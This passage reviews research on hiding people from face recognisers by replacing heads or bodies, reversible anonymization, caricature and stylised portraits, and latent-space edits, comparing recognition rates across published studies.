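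Linking photos matters most when a user edits one photo and leaves the others alone. With a single blacked-out head and photos from different events, linking raised accuracy from 15% to 39%. Linking can also lower accuracy because of matching errors. Without a step that removed links between probable non-matches, accuracy on unedited same-event photos fell from 91.5% to 67.3%.

Oh then ran the full system on a separate test set, with 581 people for same-event photos and 199 for different events. Blacking out every head reduced accuracy from 86.4% to 71.3% within events and from 51.1% to 23.9% across them, which is still about 12 times chance. The system identified people less often in unedited photos from a new event (51.1%) than in blacked-out photos from an event with tagged pictures (71.3%), so keeping tagged photos of the same party off the web would protect Anna better than blacking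 out her head.

She would need to keep nearly all of them off, since a few tags are enough. When heads were visible and each person had an average of only 1.25 tagged photos, the system identified people correctly in 56.8% of cases within events and 31.9% across events. Oh regards such results as a lower bound on the threat because the system used only pixels. Time stamps, locations and lists of friends would give it more clues.

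### Painting in a new head

Qianru Sun and Liqian Ma designed and trained the head generator in Oh's thesis, and Oh measured how well it hid people's identities. The generator works in two stages because a head that faces the wrong way looks fake even when it is well rendered.

The first stage decides where the features of the face should go. It produces 68 landmarks, which are points along the jaw, eyes, nose and mouth. If the original head is visible, ordinary software detects them. If someone has already blacked out the head, a network has to guess them from the body and the scene. One version of the network describes the landmarks L as

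L = sR(L̄ + Φq) + t

Here L̄ is the average three-dimensional face shape, and Φ holds 34 typical ways faces differ from it. The network predicts how much of each to add (q), and then the size s, the rotation R and the position t. This restricts it to plausible face shapes. During training, a second network learns to distinguish predicted landmarks from detected ones, while the first learns to make them hard to distinguish.

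In the second stage, another generator receives the landmarks and the photo with the head blurred or blacked out. Its input includes the whole body and the background so that skin, hair and neck can blend into the surroundings, but only the head region of its output goes into the final photo. Its training again includes a network that checks for signs of forgery, as well as a penalty for every difference from the original head.

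That penalty seems odd for a privacy tool, since it rewards the generator for restoring the person. But when the head is blacked out and the generator has never seen the person, it lacks the information to restore them, so it produces a different identity. A blurred head retains some of that information, so recognition rates are higher.

Oh compared a recogniser that uses only the head with one that uses the head and the body. The last column below gives the share of photos in which the second recogniser's most influential pixel was inside the head region.

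| Edit | Head only | Head and body | Attention on the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 88.3% | 72.2% |
| Blur | 52.2% | 71.6% | 3.2% |
| New head, made from the blurred photo | 37.9% | 49.1% | 66.7% |
| Black box | 2.1% | 67.0% | 14.0% |
| New head, made from the blacked-out photo | 5.6% | 17.4% | 71.0% |
| Another person's head pasted in | 1.2% | 7.1% | 67.5% |

The new heads in the table use guessed landmarks. When the landmarks were detected on the original face instead, a head made from the blacked-out photo led to recognition in 21.4% of cases rather than 17.4%, so the shape of the face also reveals a little about identity. The results also held for a recogniser built on the older AlexNet, whose recognition rate fell from 63.2% with a black box to 16.6% with a new head.

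### Why a new head hides more than a black box

The recogniser identified 67.0% of people whose heads were covered by a black box but only 17.4% of people given a new head, even though the black box removes everything in the head region. The last column suggests that the recogniser relies on the body when the head is blacked out, while a realistic head draws its attention back to the head region, where the evidence is false. Pasting in a real stranger's head reduces recognition further, but the result blends badly with the photo.

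This also limits what head replacement can achieve, because the picture still contains all the information the recogniser used to reach 67.0%. Suppose the recogniser's owner blackens every head region before running it. A photo with a new head then becomes identical to a photo with a black box, and recognition returns to 67.0%. Accuracy on unedited photos also falls from 88.3% to 67.0%, unless software can detect the generated heads and blacken only those. In a game between user and recogniser that included this counter-measure, the user could not guarantee a recognition rate below 67.0% by changing only the head.

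The body would be less useful for identifying someone in photos from another day. The 88.3% for unedited photos is close to Oh's same-event figures, so many of the test photos probably had a tagged photo from the same occasion. A related test looked at people whose faces a detector could not find, mostly because they had turned away or their faces were covered. An extended version of naeil identified about 80% of them when tagged photos could come from the same event, but only about 20% when the tagged photos came from different events.

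### Choosing how different the new face is

The first generator offered no control over the identity of the new face. *A Hybrid Model for Identity Obfuscation by Face Replacement* (Sun, Tewari and colleagues, 2018) added this control with a three-dimensional model that describes a face with 257 numbers. Of these, 160 describe the person's face shape and colouring, and the other 97 describe expression, head position and lighting. The method estimates all 257 from the photo, then replaces most of the 160 with those of a different face type. It keeps the rest, including three for overall skin tone, so that the new face matches the neck and hands. A second network then paints the hair and fine detail around the face.

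The replacement comes from one of 15 typical faces, which the researchers found by grouping the people in their training photos. The table shows results for photos in which the face and hair were both blacked out before being replaced. Twenty people per method decided within a second whether each picture looked real, and they judged 93% of unedited photos to be real.

| New head | Recognised, head only | Recognised, head and body | Judged real | Chosen as least like the original |
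|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, guessed landmarks | 9.7% | 19.7% | 15% | 20.1% |
| Earlier generator, detected landmarks | 12.7% | 24.0% | 34% | 4.1% |
| Face model, no replacement | 14.2% | 25.7% | 41% | 2.9% |
| Face model, nearest typical face | 11.8% | 23.5% | 45% | 6.2% |
| Face model, middle typical face | 9.3% | 22.4% | 39% | 31.3% |
| Face model, furthest typical face | 7.1% | 18.1% | 33% | 35.4% |

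The six figures in the last column, which Sun and colleagues call a confusion rate, are shares of a vote and add up to 100%. Participants saw an original head beside the new ones and picked the one furthest from it in identity. Their votes show that people notice the choice of face model settings, but not how often people failed to recognise someone or whether a friend scrolling past the whole photo would still recognise Anna.

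Even in the best setting, the edited images passed as real less than half the time, which is a weak basis for calling the edit pleasant. But image generators have improved a great deal since 2018, so these realism scores are a poor guide to what a user could produce now.

Hair mattered almost as much as the face. When Sun and colleagues gave people the furthest typical face but kept their own hair, in a version that started from the visible face, the head-only recogniser still identified 47.6% of them correctly. In another comparison, where the face was blurred but the identity was not changed, blurring the hair too reduced recognition from 59.9% to 25.8%. A face swap that keeps the hairstyle may therefore look like a complete disguise to strangers but be much less effective against a recogniser.

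### Whether the recogniser has made an error

A recogniser that identifies Anna from her dress when her head is missing seems robust, and it can be certified. Let the allowed set S(x) contain every photo that agrees with x outside the head region. A recogniser that first paints this region black then processes the same image for every photo in S(x), so its answer cannot change under any head replacement. In Oh's test, it would identify 67.0% of people correctly.

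But the allowed set also contains the photo in which someone has pasted Ben's head onto Anna's body. The certified recogniser still labels it "Anna", which matches the recorded identity, but almost every viewer would call this a mistake. The certificate is easy to get because the recogniser ignores the head, the part of the picture that people rely on most.

Recognising Anna by her dress also shouldn't be called robustness because a change of clothes leaves her the same person by any standard, and a recogniser that is robust within the semantic class has to tolerate it. A recogniser that relies on her dress may fail when she changes it, even though it can still identify her after a head replacement that, to viewers, takes the photo out of the class. The fall from 71.3% to 23.9% between events, with every head blacked out, shows how large this weakness can be. It may not matter to an investigator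 who wants to know where Anna was on Saturday, because Saturday's dress is enough to identify her. Relying on clothes would be dangerous for an access check, however, since anybody can put on a similar coat.

A recogniser can fail to name Anna in two ways. It may confidently name Clara, who was not in front of the camera and whom no viewer would see in the picture, so its answer is wrong by either standard. Or it may recognise nobody, as would a stranger looking at the picture. Recognition rates like those above count both as failures, because they require the recogniser to give its best guess.

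Oh's confidence scores suggest that the second kind would be common in practice. The average score of the best guess was 0.63 for unedited photos and −0.52 for heads generated from a black region. A recogniser that gives a name only when the score is above a threshold would mostly return no name for such photos. Oh welcomes this for ethical reasons, since a tool that hid Anna by getting Clara identified in her place would only move the harm to Clara. Returning no name also weakens the claim that the new head deceives the recogniser. It achieves Anna's aim, but it is also a reasonable result for a photo containing a face that is new to the recogniser.

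### Generated heads in driving footage

Companies that develop self-driving cars have a different reason to replace heads. Privacy law protects the many pedestrians in their recordings, but blurring hides where a pedestrian is looking. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) tested whether a generated head can remove a pedestrian's identity while preserving the direction of their gaze.

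The software finds each person, fits a three-dimensional body model and blurs the head. An image generator then paints a new head over the blur. It uses the body model to orient the head and an artificial reference face to keep the invented person fairly consistent from frame to frame. Because the original face is blurred, the generator receives only its coarse colour and lighting.

To test the result, the researchers simulated an attacker who had the original frames. They used the face recogniser ArcFace to find the original face with the embedding nearest to that of each edited face. With generated heads, the match was correct in 6.2% of cases on the researchers' own recordings and 6.4% on PP4AV, a public set of driving images. With blur alone, the rates were 4.0% and 3.3%. LDFA, an earlier replacement method that the researchers reproduced, protected identities far less well, with rates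 of 64.9% and 78.5%.

Some of LDFA's failures were faces that its detector missed, so they were left unedited. Among the faces it did process, ArcFace still found the original 57.8% and 75.5% of the time. Buettner and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the generators, because the two complete systems also use different detectors and replace regions of different sizes. Even so, a picture from LDFA scored almost perfectly for realism, so a realistic new face doesn't show that the original identity has been removed.

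Plain blur protected privacy better than the generated heads here, the reverse of Oh's result. This is probably because Buettner and colleagues gave ArcFace only a crop around the face, so it could not rely on the body when the face was blurred, and because their blur is much stronger. For a head 200 pixels tall, their blur would have a width of about 60 pixels, compared with 20 for Oh's. When they blurred faces lightly, ArcFace found 49.8% and 57.0% of the originals.

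Generated heads keep images more useful than blur does. On Buettner and colleagues' own footage, a standard measure of how well software locates joints and facial points was 54.1 with blur and 79.6 with generated heads. Generated heads also allowed a few more matches. In a harder test for the attacker, ArcFace had to find each person in an unedited frame five frames later. It succeeded in 6.8% of cases with generated heads and 2.5% with blur. But it succeeded in only 18.6% of cases with unedited faces, because the faces were small, so this test is weak evidence of how well the edits would prevent recognition in close-up photos. Buettner and colleagues did not test recognition from clothes or surroundings, which in Oh's work was the main weakness of hiding only the head.

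### Replacing the whole body

If people could recognize Anna by her dress, she could replace that too. *My Body My Choice* (Çiftçi, Tanrıverdi and Demir, 2024) proposes letting people in a shared photo choose among several edits. The software can delete a person and fill in the background, or swap their whole body for a different one in the same pose. For the swap, it searches a library of people doing the same activity and uses the one who looks least like the original as its guide.

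Çiftçi and colleagues tried the body swap on Market1501, a collection of surveillance pictures for matching pedestrians. A recogniser's top match was correct for 61.3% of the original pictures and 25.8% of the edited ones. But the right person was still among its top 20 matches 87.1% of the time, down from 96.8%, so the edit would make little difference to a police officer working through a shortlist of that length. The test was also small, since every matching accuracy the researchers report fits a sample of 31 pictures.

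In a larger comparison, *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization Using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zwick, Klemp and colleagues, 2024) tests its own body generator, FADM, and an older one, DeepPrivacy2, against simple edits to the whole body. The table shows how often the top match from OSNet, a whole-body pedestrian recogniser, was correct on two datasets, Market1501 and LaST.

| Edit to the whole body | Market1501 | LaST |
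|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 69.6% |
| Blur | 13.1% | 21.6% |
| Solid mask | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 40.8% | 3.4% |
| FADM | 67.8% | 41.6% |

FADM made the most realistic pictures by the researchers' measures, but it hid people least of the edits in the table. Image generators of this type normally start from pure noise and remove it step by step. FADM instead starts from the original person with noise added, at least 40% of the way from pure noise to the original. This preserves skin colour, build and the lighting of the scene, and evidently enough of the person's appearance for OSNet to recognise them. Zwick and colleagues describe the choice of starting point as a control over how strongly the method anonymises.

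The results for DeepPrivacy2 were 40.8% on one collection and 3.4% on the other, so no single rate can describe the protection that an edit gives. Replacing the body also doesn't remove everything that can identify a person. Even with a solid mask, which leaves only an outline and the background, OSNet identified the person correctly in 12.7% of cases on Market1501. Deleting the person altogether would remove the outline but leave her friends and the restaurant in the photo.

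### Reversing the edit

When a generator fills in a blacked-out head region, the new head holds no information about the original face. Many newer tools start from the original face instead, to preserve expression and pose, so somebody may be able to reverse the edit. Some tools are designed to allow this. For example, a court might need to identify a suspect in footage that the police have anonymised, and a secret key is meant to prevent anyone else from doing so.

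*Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models* (Labarbarie, Itier and Puech, 2025) describes a tool that replaces a face with a different, realistic one. An image generator turns the original face into a long list of random-looking numbers, z, by a reversible process. A 128-bit secret key determines a list r of the same length, in which every entry is +1 or −1. The tool multiplies z by r entry by entry, then runs the process backwards to turn the result into a picture. Because the numbers in z are as likely to be positive as negative, flipping some of their signs gives another random-looking list, and so another realistic face.

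Doing the same again undoes the edit, since every entry of r times itself is 1:

r · (r · z) = z

With invented numbers, multiplying z = (0.5, −1.2, 0.3) elementwise by the key r = (−1, 1, −1) gives (−0.5, −1.2, −0.3). Multiplying by r again restores z. A different key flips different signs and gives the identity of a third person.

Labarbarie and colleagues compared each edited face with another photo of the same person, using a threshold set for at most 1 false match in 1,000. ArcFace matched 99.1% of the pairs before the edit, 0.6% after it, and 70.5% once the right key had restored the face. Recovery failed completely if a single bit of the key was wrong. The algebra is exact, but recovery with the right key was still imperfect because the generator runs backwards only approximately and the software has to find the outline of the face again in the edited picture.

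A recogniser without the key treats the face in such a portrait as a stranger's, but anyone who has the key can get most of what they need to identify Anna from the picture. The key is a number that does not appear in the picture, and Anna has to trust whoever holds it for as long as the photo exists.

An earlier tool, G2Face, is designed to make reversible edits. It hides data about the original face inside the edited picture and requires no key to extract it. In tests by Labarbarie and colleagues, ArcFace matched 76.3% of the faces that G2Face had restored, so anyone with the software could undo most of its edits, including people the designers didn't have in mind.

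An outsider may also be able to reverse a replacement in a way the designers didn't plan. *NullFace* (Kung, Varanka and colleagues, 2025) changes a face by computing its embedding e and guiding an image generator towards −λe, which is e with every sign reversed and scaled by a number λ. No embedding has a lower cosine similarity to the original. If the new face matched the guide exactly, an attacker who knew the method could compute its embedding, reverse the signs and search for Anna with the result. The generator follows the guide only in part, because it is also meant to keep her gaze and expression, so the attack might recover little. A privacy test that only checks whether the new face matches the old one would not show whether the attack works.

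## Caricature and drawn portraits

A generated head replaces Anna's face with a stranger's, whereas a caricature keeps her face but changes it in two ways. The artist exaggerates her distinctive features and redraws her in ink or paint, which replaces the photo's skin texture, shading and colours. Either change can occur alone. Software can lengthen a chin in a picture that still looks like a photo, and a painter can give a sitter the correct proportions. Recognisers work well on mildly exaggerated faces and much less well on redrawn ones.

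### Face space and the caricature formula

Psychologists often describe a face as a point in a "face space", whose axes are measurements such as the length of the nose. The average face is at the centre. The further a face lies from the centre, the more distinctive it is, and its direction from the centre is what makes it this person's face. To exaggerate a face is to move it further out in the same direction:

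c = m + k(x − m)

Here x is a measurement of the person's face, m is the average for that measurement, k is the strength of the exaggeration, and c is the same measurement in the caricature. Suppose the average nose is 5.0 cm long and Anna's is 5.5 cm. With k = 1.25, the caricature's nose is 5.0 + 1.25 × 0.5 = 5.625 cm long. If her mouth is of average width, its width stays the same for every k.

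With k = 1 the face does not change. A value between 0 and 1 gives an anticaricature, a more ordinary version of the face. At k = 0 every face becomes the average face.

### A recogniser's view of exaggerated faces

Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, applied this formula to laser scans of 140 heads, half men's and half women's. They described each head by its differences from an average head, in shape and in skin colouring, and multiplied all the differences by k, using values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25. They then rendered every version from five viewpoints, from the front to 60 degrees to the side, under two kinds of lighting, which gave 140 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 7,000 images. Because none of the images were redrawn in another medium, the test isolates exaggeration.

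The researchers ran the images through two recognisers. The larger was trained on about 5.7 million images of 58,020 people, and the smaller on about 494,000 images of 10,575 people. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random pair of images of the same person gets a higher similarity score than a random pair of images of different people. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The two people in each different-person pair were of the same gender, which makes the test harder.

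| Strength k | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger recogniser | 0.735 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Smaller recogniser | 0.673 | 0.911 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Accuracy rises with k in both rows, but most of the rise occurs between the anticaricatures and the original faces. The larger recogniser scores 1.000 on the original faces, so it has no room to improve, and the smaller one gains only 0.002 from exaggeration.

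The similarity scores are more informative than the AUC. As k increases, the scores of different-person pairs gradually fall. The scores of same-person pairs stay at roughly the same level but vary less, because viewpoint and lighting affect the embedding of a distinctive face less. The two groups therefore overlap less, so a threshold between them produces fewer errors. At the weakest strengths the reverse happens, and the larger recogniser groups faces by viewpoint and lighting instead of by person.

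Hill and colleagues also compared each altered face with its original. For the recogniser, the versions at 0.75 and 1.25 were nearly equivalent to the original, while those at 0.25 and 0.5 were less similar. Mild caricature thus makes a face less similar to other people's faces while keeping it close to the original.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an embedding has one part that all faces share and an individual part proportional to k. Let Anna's embedding be (2, k, 0) and a stranger's (2, 0, k). Their cosine similarity is 4/(4 + k²), which is 0.98 at k = 0.25, 0.80 at k = 1 and 0.72 at k = 1.25. The shared part makes the two embeddings similar, and exaggeration reduces its weight. Anna's caricature at k = 1.25 has a similarity above 0.99 to her original face, compared with 0.94 for her anticaricature at k = 0.25.

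In this example, Anna's caricature would match her photo at a threshold of 0.6 until k reached 11, when her nose would be 10.5 cm long. Real embeddings don't change so regularly, and a network's output is unpredictable for a nose unlike any in its training data. Hill and colleagues tested no exaggeration stronger than 1.25, so their result covers only slightly exaggerated faces. Their AUC figures also seem to come from pairs with the same k, whereas someone searching for Anna would compare her caricature with an ordinary photo. The comparison with the originals suggests that this would work too, but it measures similarity rather than match rate.

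### How people recognise caricatures

The formula comes from research on human perception. In *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987) used a program Brennan wrote to exaggerate line drawings. The program traces a photo as 169 points joined by 37 lines, aligns the pupils with those of an average face of the same sex, and moves every point away from the corresponding point on the average face.

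Twenty graduate students at Stanford tried to name 18 people from their own department. Each student saw six faces as anticaricatures, six as plain tracings and six as caricatures, and had up to a minute per face.

| Drawing | k | Named correctly | Average time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticaricature | 0.5 | 27% | 12.3 s |
| Plain tracing | 1 | 38% | 6.4 s |
| Caricature | 1.5 | 33% | 3.2 s |

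The students named caricatures about twice as fast as plain tracings. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, although a study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. When the students chose the best likeness of each person, the average strength of their choices was about 1.16, which fell between the nearest available drawings at 1 and 1.25.

In a second experiment, 20 undergraduates who did not know the people depicted compared the drawings with photos, either side by side or just after seeing the photos, and rated each drawing's likeness on a seven-point scale. The plain tracings scored 4.12, the anticaricatures at k = 0.75 scored 3.75, and the caricatures at k = 1.25 scored 3.29. Apparently, people who have only just seen a face notice that the caricature is inaccurate, while those who know it well find a slight exaggeration natural.

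A common explanation is that people remember a face by how it differs from an average. *Coding spatial variations in faces and Simple shapes*, a later paper by Rhodes, accepts this explanation and concludes from the evidence that people recognise caricatures as well as, or better than, accurate pictures. *Facial Distinctiveness and the Power of Caricatures* found the same in two experiments with line drawings and one with photographic images. The evidence on likeness is less consistent. In *The Caricaturing and Prototype Effect on Famous Face Identification*, participants rated unaltered photos of famous people as better likenesses than versions exaggerated by 30% or 60%.

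People who know a face can still recognise it when it is moderately exaggerated, so it matters little for robustness whether they recognise caricatures slightly better or slightly worse than accurate pictures.

### Match rates for hand-drawn caricatures

Recognisers performed far worse on artists' caricatures. The standard test collection is WebCaricature, by Huo, Li and colleagues (2017), with 6,042 caricatures and 5,974 photos of 252 celebrities. For the search task, the researchers set aside half of the people for testing, stored one photo of each and looked for the best match to each caricature. Their best system ranked the right person first in 55.4% of cases and in the top ten in 87.0%. In verification, it accepted 65.8% of true caricature-and-photo pairs at a false accept rate of 1 in 100, and 39.1% at 1 in 1,000.

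Recognisers normally crop a face by the position of the eyes. If an artist has stretched the lower half of the face, the nose and mouth land in the wrong place, and the chin may fall outside the picture. Huo and colleagues cropped by the outline of the face instead, which raised the share of correct first matches from 35.1% to 49.9%. Also adjusting for the general difference between drawings and photos raised it to 55.4%.

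Even these figures were generous, because people had marked the facial features on every caricature by hand, whereas an automatic system first has to find the face. Garg, Peri and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Cross Modal Learning for Caricature Verification and Identification(CaVINet)*, tried a popular face detector on their own collection of caricatures and photos. It returned a face region for 99.6% of photos but only 89.2% of caricatures, and some of those regions were wrong, including one that contained only an enormous mouth. The researchers then trained a network on both caricatures and photos. It correctly judged whether a caricature and a photo showed the same person 91% of the time when it had seen other pictures of that person in training, but only 75% of the time when the person was new.

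Shi, Deb and Jain (2018), in *WarpGAN*, compared artists' caricatures with a computer's. Their generator changes the texture of a photo and also bends the face by moving 16 control points. A second network tries to identify the person in each result during training, which pushes the generator to keep the face recognisable. The researchers stored one photo of each person in the WebCaricature test set and searched for matches with two recognisers, one commercial and one, SphereFace, open to anyone:

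| Picture to identify | Commercial recogniser | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|
| Another photo | 94.8% | 90.8% |
| Caricature by WarpGAN | 79.0% | 72.7% |
| Caricature by an artist | 41.3% | 45.8% |

Shi and colleagues cite Rhodes and colleagues for the claim that people recognise caricatures more accurately than the original faces, but that study found that people recognised caricatures faster and no more accurately. The contrast with machines is still striking, since both recognisers failed on more than half of the artists' caricatures.

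All these match rates come from recognisers of 2018 or earlier, and current recognisers might do considerably better on the same drawings.

### Which part of caricature defeats recognisers

Shi and colleagues' table does not separate exaggeration from redrawing, because their generator exaggerates and redraws faces together. Artists also exaggerate more boldly than the generator and work in many more styles. Five professional caricaturists rated the exaggeration in the artists' work 7.16 out of 10, compared with 4.87 for the generator's. The artists may also have drawn from photos with another expression or angle.

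Painted portraits test how well recognisers handle redrawn faces with little deliberate exaggeration. In *ArtFace*, Poh, George and Marcel (2025) compared 766 historical paintings of 210 sitters with one another. At a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000, a standard recogniser accepted 29.9% of pairs showing the same sitter. This rose to 39.7% after the researchers adapted the recogniser to portraits and combined it with an adapted version of CLIP. On photos and video frames, a good recogniser accepts more than 97% of true pairs at the same false accept rate.

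Some of this loss occurs because sitters age between portraits, and because a painter may flatter them or lack the skill to catch a likeness. But the medium itself seems to contribute to the false matches. Poh and colleagues found surprisingly high scores between portraits of different sitters when the portraits were by the same artist or in a similar style, which suggests that the recogniser treats part of the style as part of the face.

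In *StyleID*, a study of cartoons, sketches and paintings, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that recognisers trained on photos often treat a new texture or colour palette as a change of identity. These recognisers can also fail to detect exaggeration in the shape of a face. This second weakness happens to help them with caricatures, and it fits Hill and colleagues' finding that a recogniser barely distinguishes a mild caricature from the original.

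Redrawing is therefore probably the main problem. Strong, uneven exaggeration, such as a huge mouth under normal eyes, adds to it because the software then fails to find the face or crops it badly. The formula never produces such a drawing at k = 1.25, since it stretches every difference in the same proportion. This conclusion combines results from separate experiments. None of these studies tested it directly by having artists draw the same people at several strengths of exaggeration in several media.

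### Correcting the embedding of a stylised portrait

If a recogniser mistakes style for identity, its owner can try to correct the mistake. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AIFR*, do this for make-up and anime portraits made with image generators. They give content screening as an example use. Meta, for instance, has reported comparing faces in suspected scam advertisements with the profile pictures of public figures.

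Retraining the recogniser would change its embeddings, and the company would have to recompute those of everyone in its collection. The researchers instead leave the recogniser, a version of ArcFace, as it is and insert a small correction module halfway through. The first half of the network turns a portrait x into a grid H of 14 × 14 locations, with 256 numbers at each. The module adds a correction ΔH, and the second half turns the result into an embedding z:

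z = back(H + ΔH), where ΔH = s · M · R

R holds a proposed correction for each location. M gives each location a weight between 0 and 1, so the module can, for example, change the area around the eyes but not the cheeks. The number s, also between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction for the whole picture. It should be close to 0 for a portrait that the recogniser already handles well.

The module trains on stylised portraits and ordinary photos of the same people. It learns to move each portrait's embedding towards a weighted sum of the embedding of one photo (weight 0.3) and the average embedding of several (weight 0.7). Once trained, it needs only the stylised portrait. The module has 1.2 million parameters, compared with 65 million in the recogniser, and adds less than 3 milliseconds per picture.

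Dai and colleagues set the threshold to give a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 on ordinary photos, then measured the true accept rate on portraits of people who were not in the module's training data. The last column shows results for the network from the StyleID study, which they tested only on anime.

| Portraits | ArcFace | ArcFace with correction | StyleID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up, same generator as in training | 56.8% | 88.1% | – |
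| Make-up, new generator | 40.9% | 51.5% | – |
| Anime, same generator as in training | 75.5% | 92.5% | 37.5% |
| Anime, three new generators | 52.3% | 60.2% | 25.1% |

The average for generators used in training rises from 66.1% to 90.3%, which closes most of the gap to ordinary photos. For new generators, the gain is only 8 to 11 percentage points. The module has evidently learned more about the styles of particular generators than about stylised faces in general. A company could train it on more generators, but users have many to choose from and could pick one that wasn't included.

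Retraining the whole recogniser on the same pictures worked worse. It raised the rate for anime from the familiar generator only to 77.9%, and lowered the rate for the new generators to 32.3%, well below the untouched recogniser's rate. Far more training data might help. Dai and colleagues cite Stylized-Face, a 2025 dataset on the scale of a million stylised images, built to train recognisers on such faces, but they did not include a recogniser trained on it in their comparison.

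Dai and colleagues did not test artists' caricatures, so these results don't carry over to them directly. An image generator's portraits may also be easier to recognise than an artist's. PuLID, one of the new generators in the anime test, takes its description of the person partly from a face recognition model (Wang, Chen and Song, *CaricHarmony*, 2026), so its portraits may contain the same features that recognisers use. An artist who works by eye may instead capture a likeness through a raised eyebrow or a way of smiling.

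### Recognisers that follow human judgement

The low figures for StyleID in the last table seem strange, because Yun and colleagues designed it for this kind of picture. They asked people whether two stylised faces showed the same person, at different strengths of stylisation. They used the patterns in those answers to build a large artificial training set, then trained StyleID on it to recognise people across styles and agree with human viewers.

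StyleID is good at finding the right person in a small collection. Among the 50 people in Dai and colleagues' anime test, its first match was correct for 96.3% of portraits from the familiar generator and 81.3% of those from the new ones, compared with 94.9% and 78.7% for plain ArcFace. It does badly only when the threshold for accepting a pair lets through just 1 in 10,000 strangers, perhaps because it separates strangers less sharply than ArcFace does.

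Another possible reason is that the test and StyleID use different standards of identity. Dai and colleagues count an answer as correct if it names the person whose photo went into the generator, which is the recorded identity, while StyleID was trained on perceived identity. If a generator has turned a man into an anime hero who no longer looks like him, a recogniser that follows human judgement should reject the match, and the test would score this as a failure. Finding out how often that happens would require human judgements of Dai and colleagues' own portraits.

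Automatic scores and human viewers also disagree about caricatures. Wang, Chen and Song compared five caricature generators by asking 16 volunteers to rate from 1 to 10 how well each result preserved the person's identity, and by using CLIP to measure each result's similarity to the photo. The same two generators scored well below the rest on both measures. Among the other three, the researchers' own system had the lowest CLIP score (0.751, against 0.759 and 0.763) but the highest volunteer rating (6.83, against 6.03 and 6.73). The differences are small, but they are a reason not to use an automatic score to decide whether a caricature still shows the same person. CLIP is a general image model, so a face recogniser's scores might have matched the volunteers' ratings more closely.

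### Whether a caricature hides anyone

In Rhodes and colleagues' experiment, students named only about a third of the line drawings of people they knew, and they did about as badly with plain tracings as with caricatures. The drawings hid people because they lacked hair colour, texture and shading, and exaggeration added no measurable effect. Once the students heard who a drawing showed, they almost always saw the resemblance. On a social network, a caption or a party's guest list would be enough for colleagues to recognise someone in a caricature.

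Strangers cannot name Anna from an unedited photo either, so the test for them is whether they can match her caricature to a photo. *Exemplar-Based 3D Portrait Stylization* (2021) describes a similar test using 3D heads that software had shaped and coloured in the style of an artistic portrait. Twenty-nine participants tried to pick the original photo from five options, four of which the researchers had chosen for their similarity to it. They were correct 86.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The test covered only 16 heads, and comparing pictures side by side is easier than remembering a face, but an inquisitive stranger could make the same comparison using Anna's profile page.

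By perceived identity, a good caricature of Anna is usually still a picture of Anna. Most of the evidence is against Oh's classification of caricature as an edit that changes the meaning of an image. Caricaturists aim to make a person recognisable at a glance. If Anna's friends see her at once in a caricature and a recogniser fails to identify her, the recogniser has made an error by both recorded and perceived identity. A guarantee for her whole semantic class would have to cover that picture, and progress towards such a guarantee would reduce her privacy. Caricature is therefore a weaker example for Oh's argument than head replacement, where viewers do see somebody else.

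Some cartoon pictures do leave the class. The filter that gave Anna a long chin and tiny eyes may give every user the same chin and eyes. If so, it does the opposite of a caricature, because it moves all faces towards one template and removes the differences between them. The closest condition in Hill and colleagues' test is the anticaricature at k = 0.25, where the larger recogniser's AUC fell to 0.735. Making a face more ordinary is therefore a better way to hide it than making it more distinctive.

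The formula also shows that a guarantee has to stop before k reaches 0. An allowed set could contain all versions of Anna's face with k between 1 and 1.25, which is easy to state because only one number varies. If the range went down to 0, the set would include the average face, as would every other person's set. A recogniser that was robust on all of these sets would have to give everybody the same name. Somewhere between 0 and 1 the picture stops being Anna, and only viewers can judge where. Redrawing can't be limited in this way, because nobody has a numerical scale that runs from a photo through an engraving to a cartoon.

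Developers of cartoon tools for privacy do not seem to rely on the drawing style alone. *ToonerGAN* (2024) describes a system that turns photos into cartoons to defeat automatic face indexing. The system has separate modules for applying the cartoon style and for removing identity, and was trained on about 23,000 faces and their cartoon versions. An ordinary cartoon filter made for fun would not need a module for removing identity.

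## Generated changes of age, pose and expression

The caricature formula controls a face with one number. An image generator has many such numbers, the coordinates of its latent space, and changing them can make a face older, turn the head or add a smile while the result still looks like a photo. Researchers have used generators to search for the changes that a recogniser handles worst, and have described the results either as attacks or as privacy filters.

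### Searching the latent space for an edit

BoundStyle, the attack by Shapira and colleagues, uses StyleGAN3, a generator of realistic faces. It begins by finding the latent coordinates l from which the generator G reproduces a given photo. An encoder network supplies a first guess, an optimiser refines it, and a last step adjusts the generator itself to suit the photo. BoundStyle then searches for a change of coordinates δ that minimises

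sim(F(C(G(l + δ))), F(C(xₑ))), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β

G generates a face from the changed coordinates, C aligns and crops it, and F computes its embedding. xₑ is the recogniser's stored photo of the same person, sim is the cosine similarity, and β limits the size of the change.

The search starts from a random δ within the limit and takes up to 30 steps. Each step computes the gradient, which measures how the similarity would respond to a small change in each coordinate, and moves δ in the direction that lowers the similarity. If the step makes δ longer than β, the attack shrinks it back to length β.

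Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two coordinates, age and head angle, and that β = 1. The current change is δ = (0.5, 0.5), so Anna already looks a little older and her head is slightly turned. The gradient is (−2, 1), so more age lowers the similarity and more turning raises it. BoundStyle divides the gradient by its largest absolute value, giving (−1, 0.5), and subtracts it from δ with a step size of 1. The result, (1.5, 0), is longer than β, so the attack shrinks it to (1, 0). Anna's head is back in its original position, and the entire allowed change is now in her age.

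The allowed set here is again an L2 ball, but in latent space instead of pixel space. It can include a turned head or a beard, which a small ball of pixel changes cannot. But the limit β, like the strength k of a caricature, does not ensure that the face still looks like Anna.

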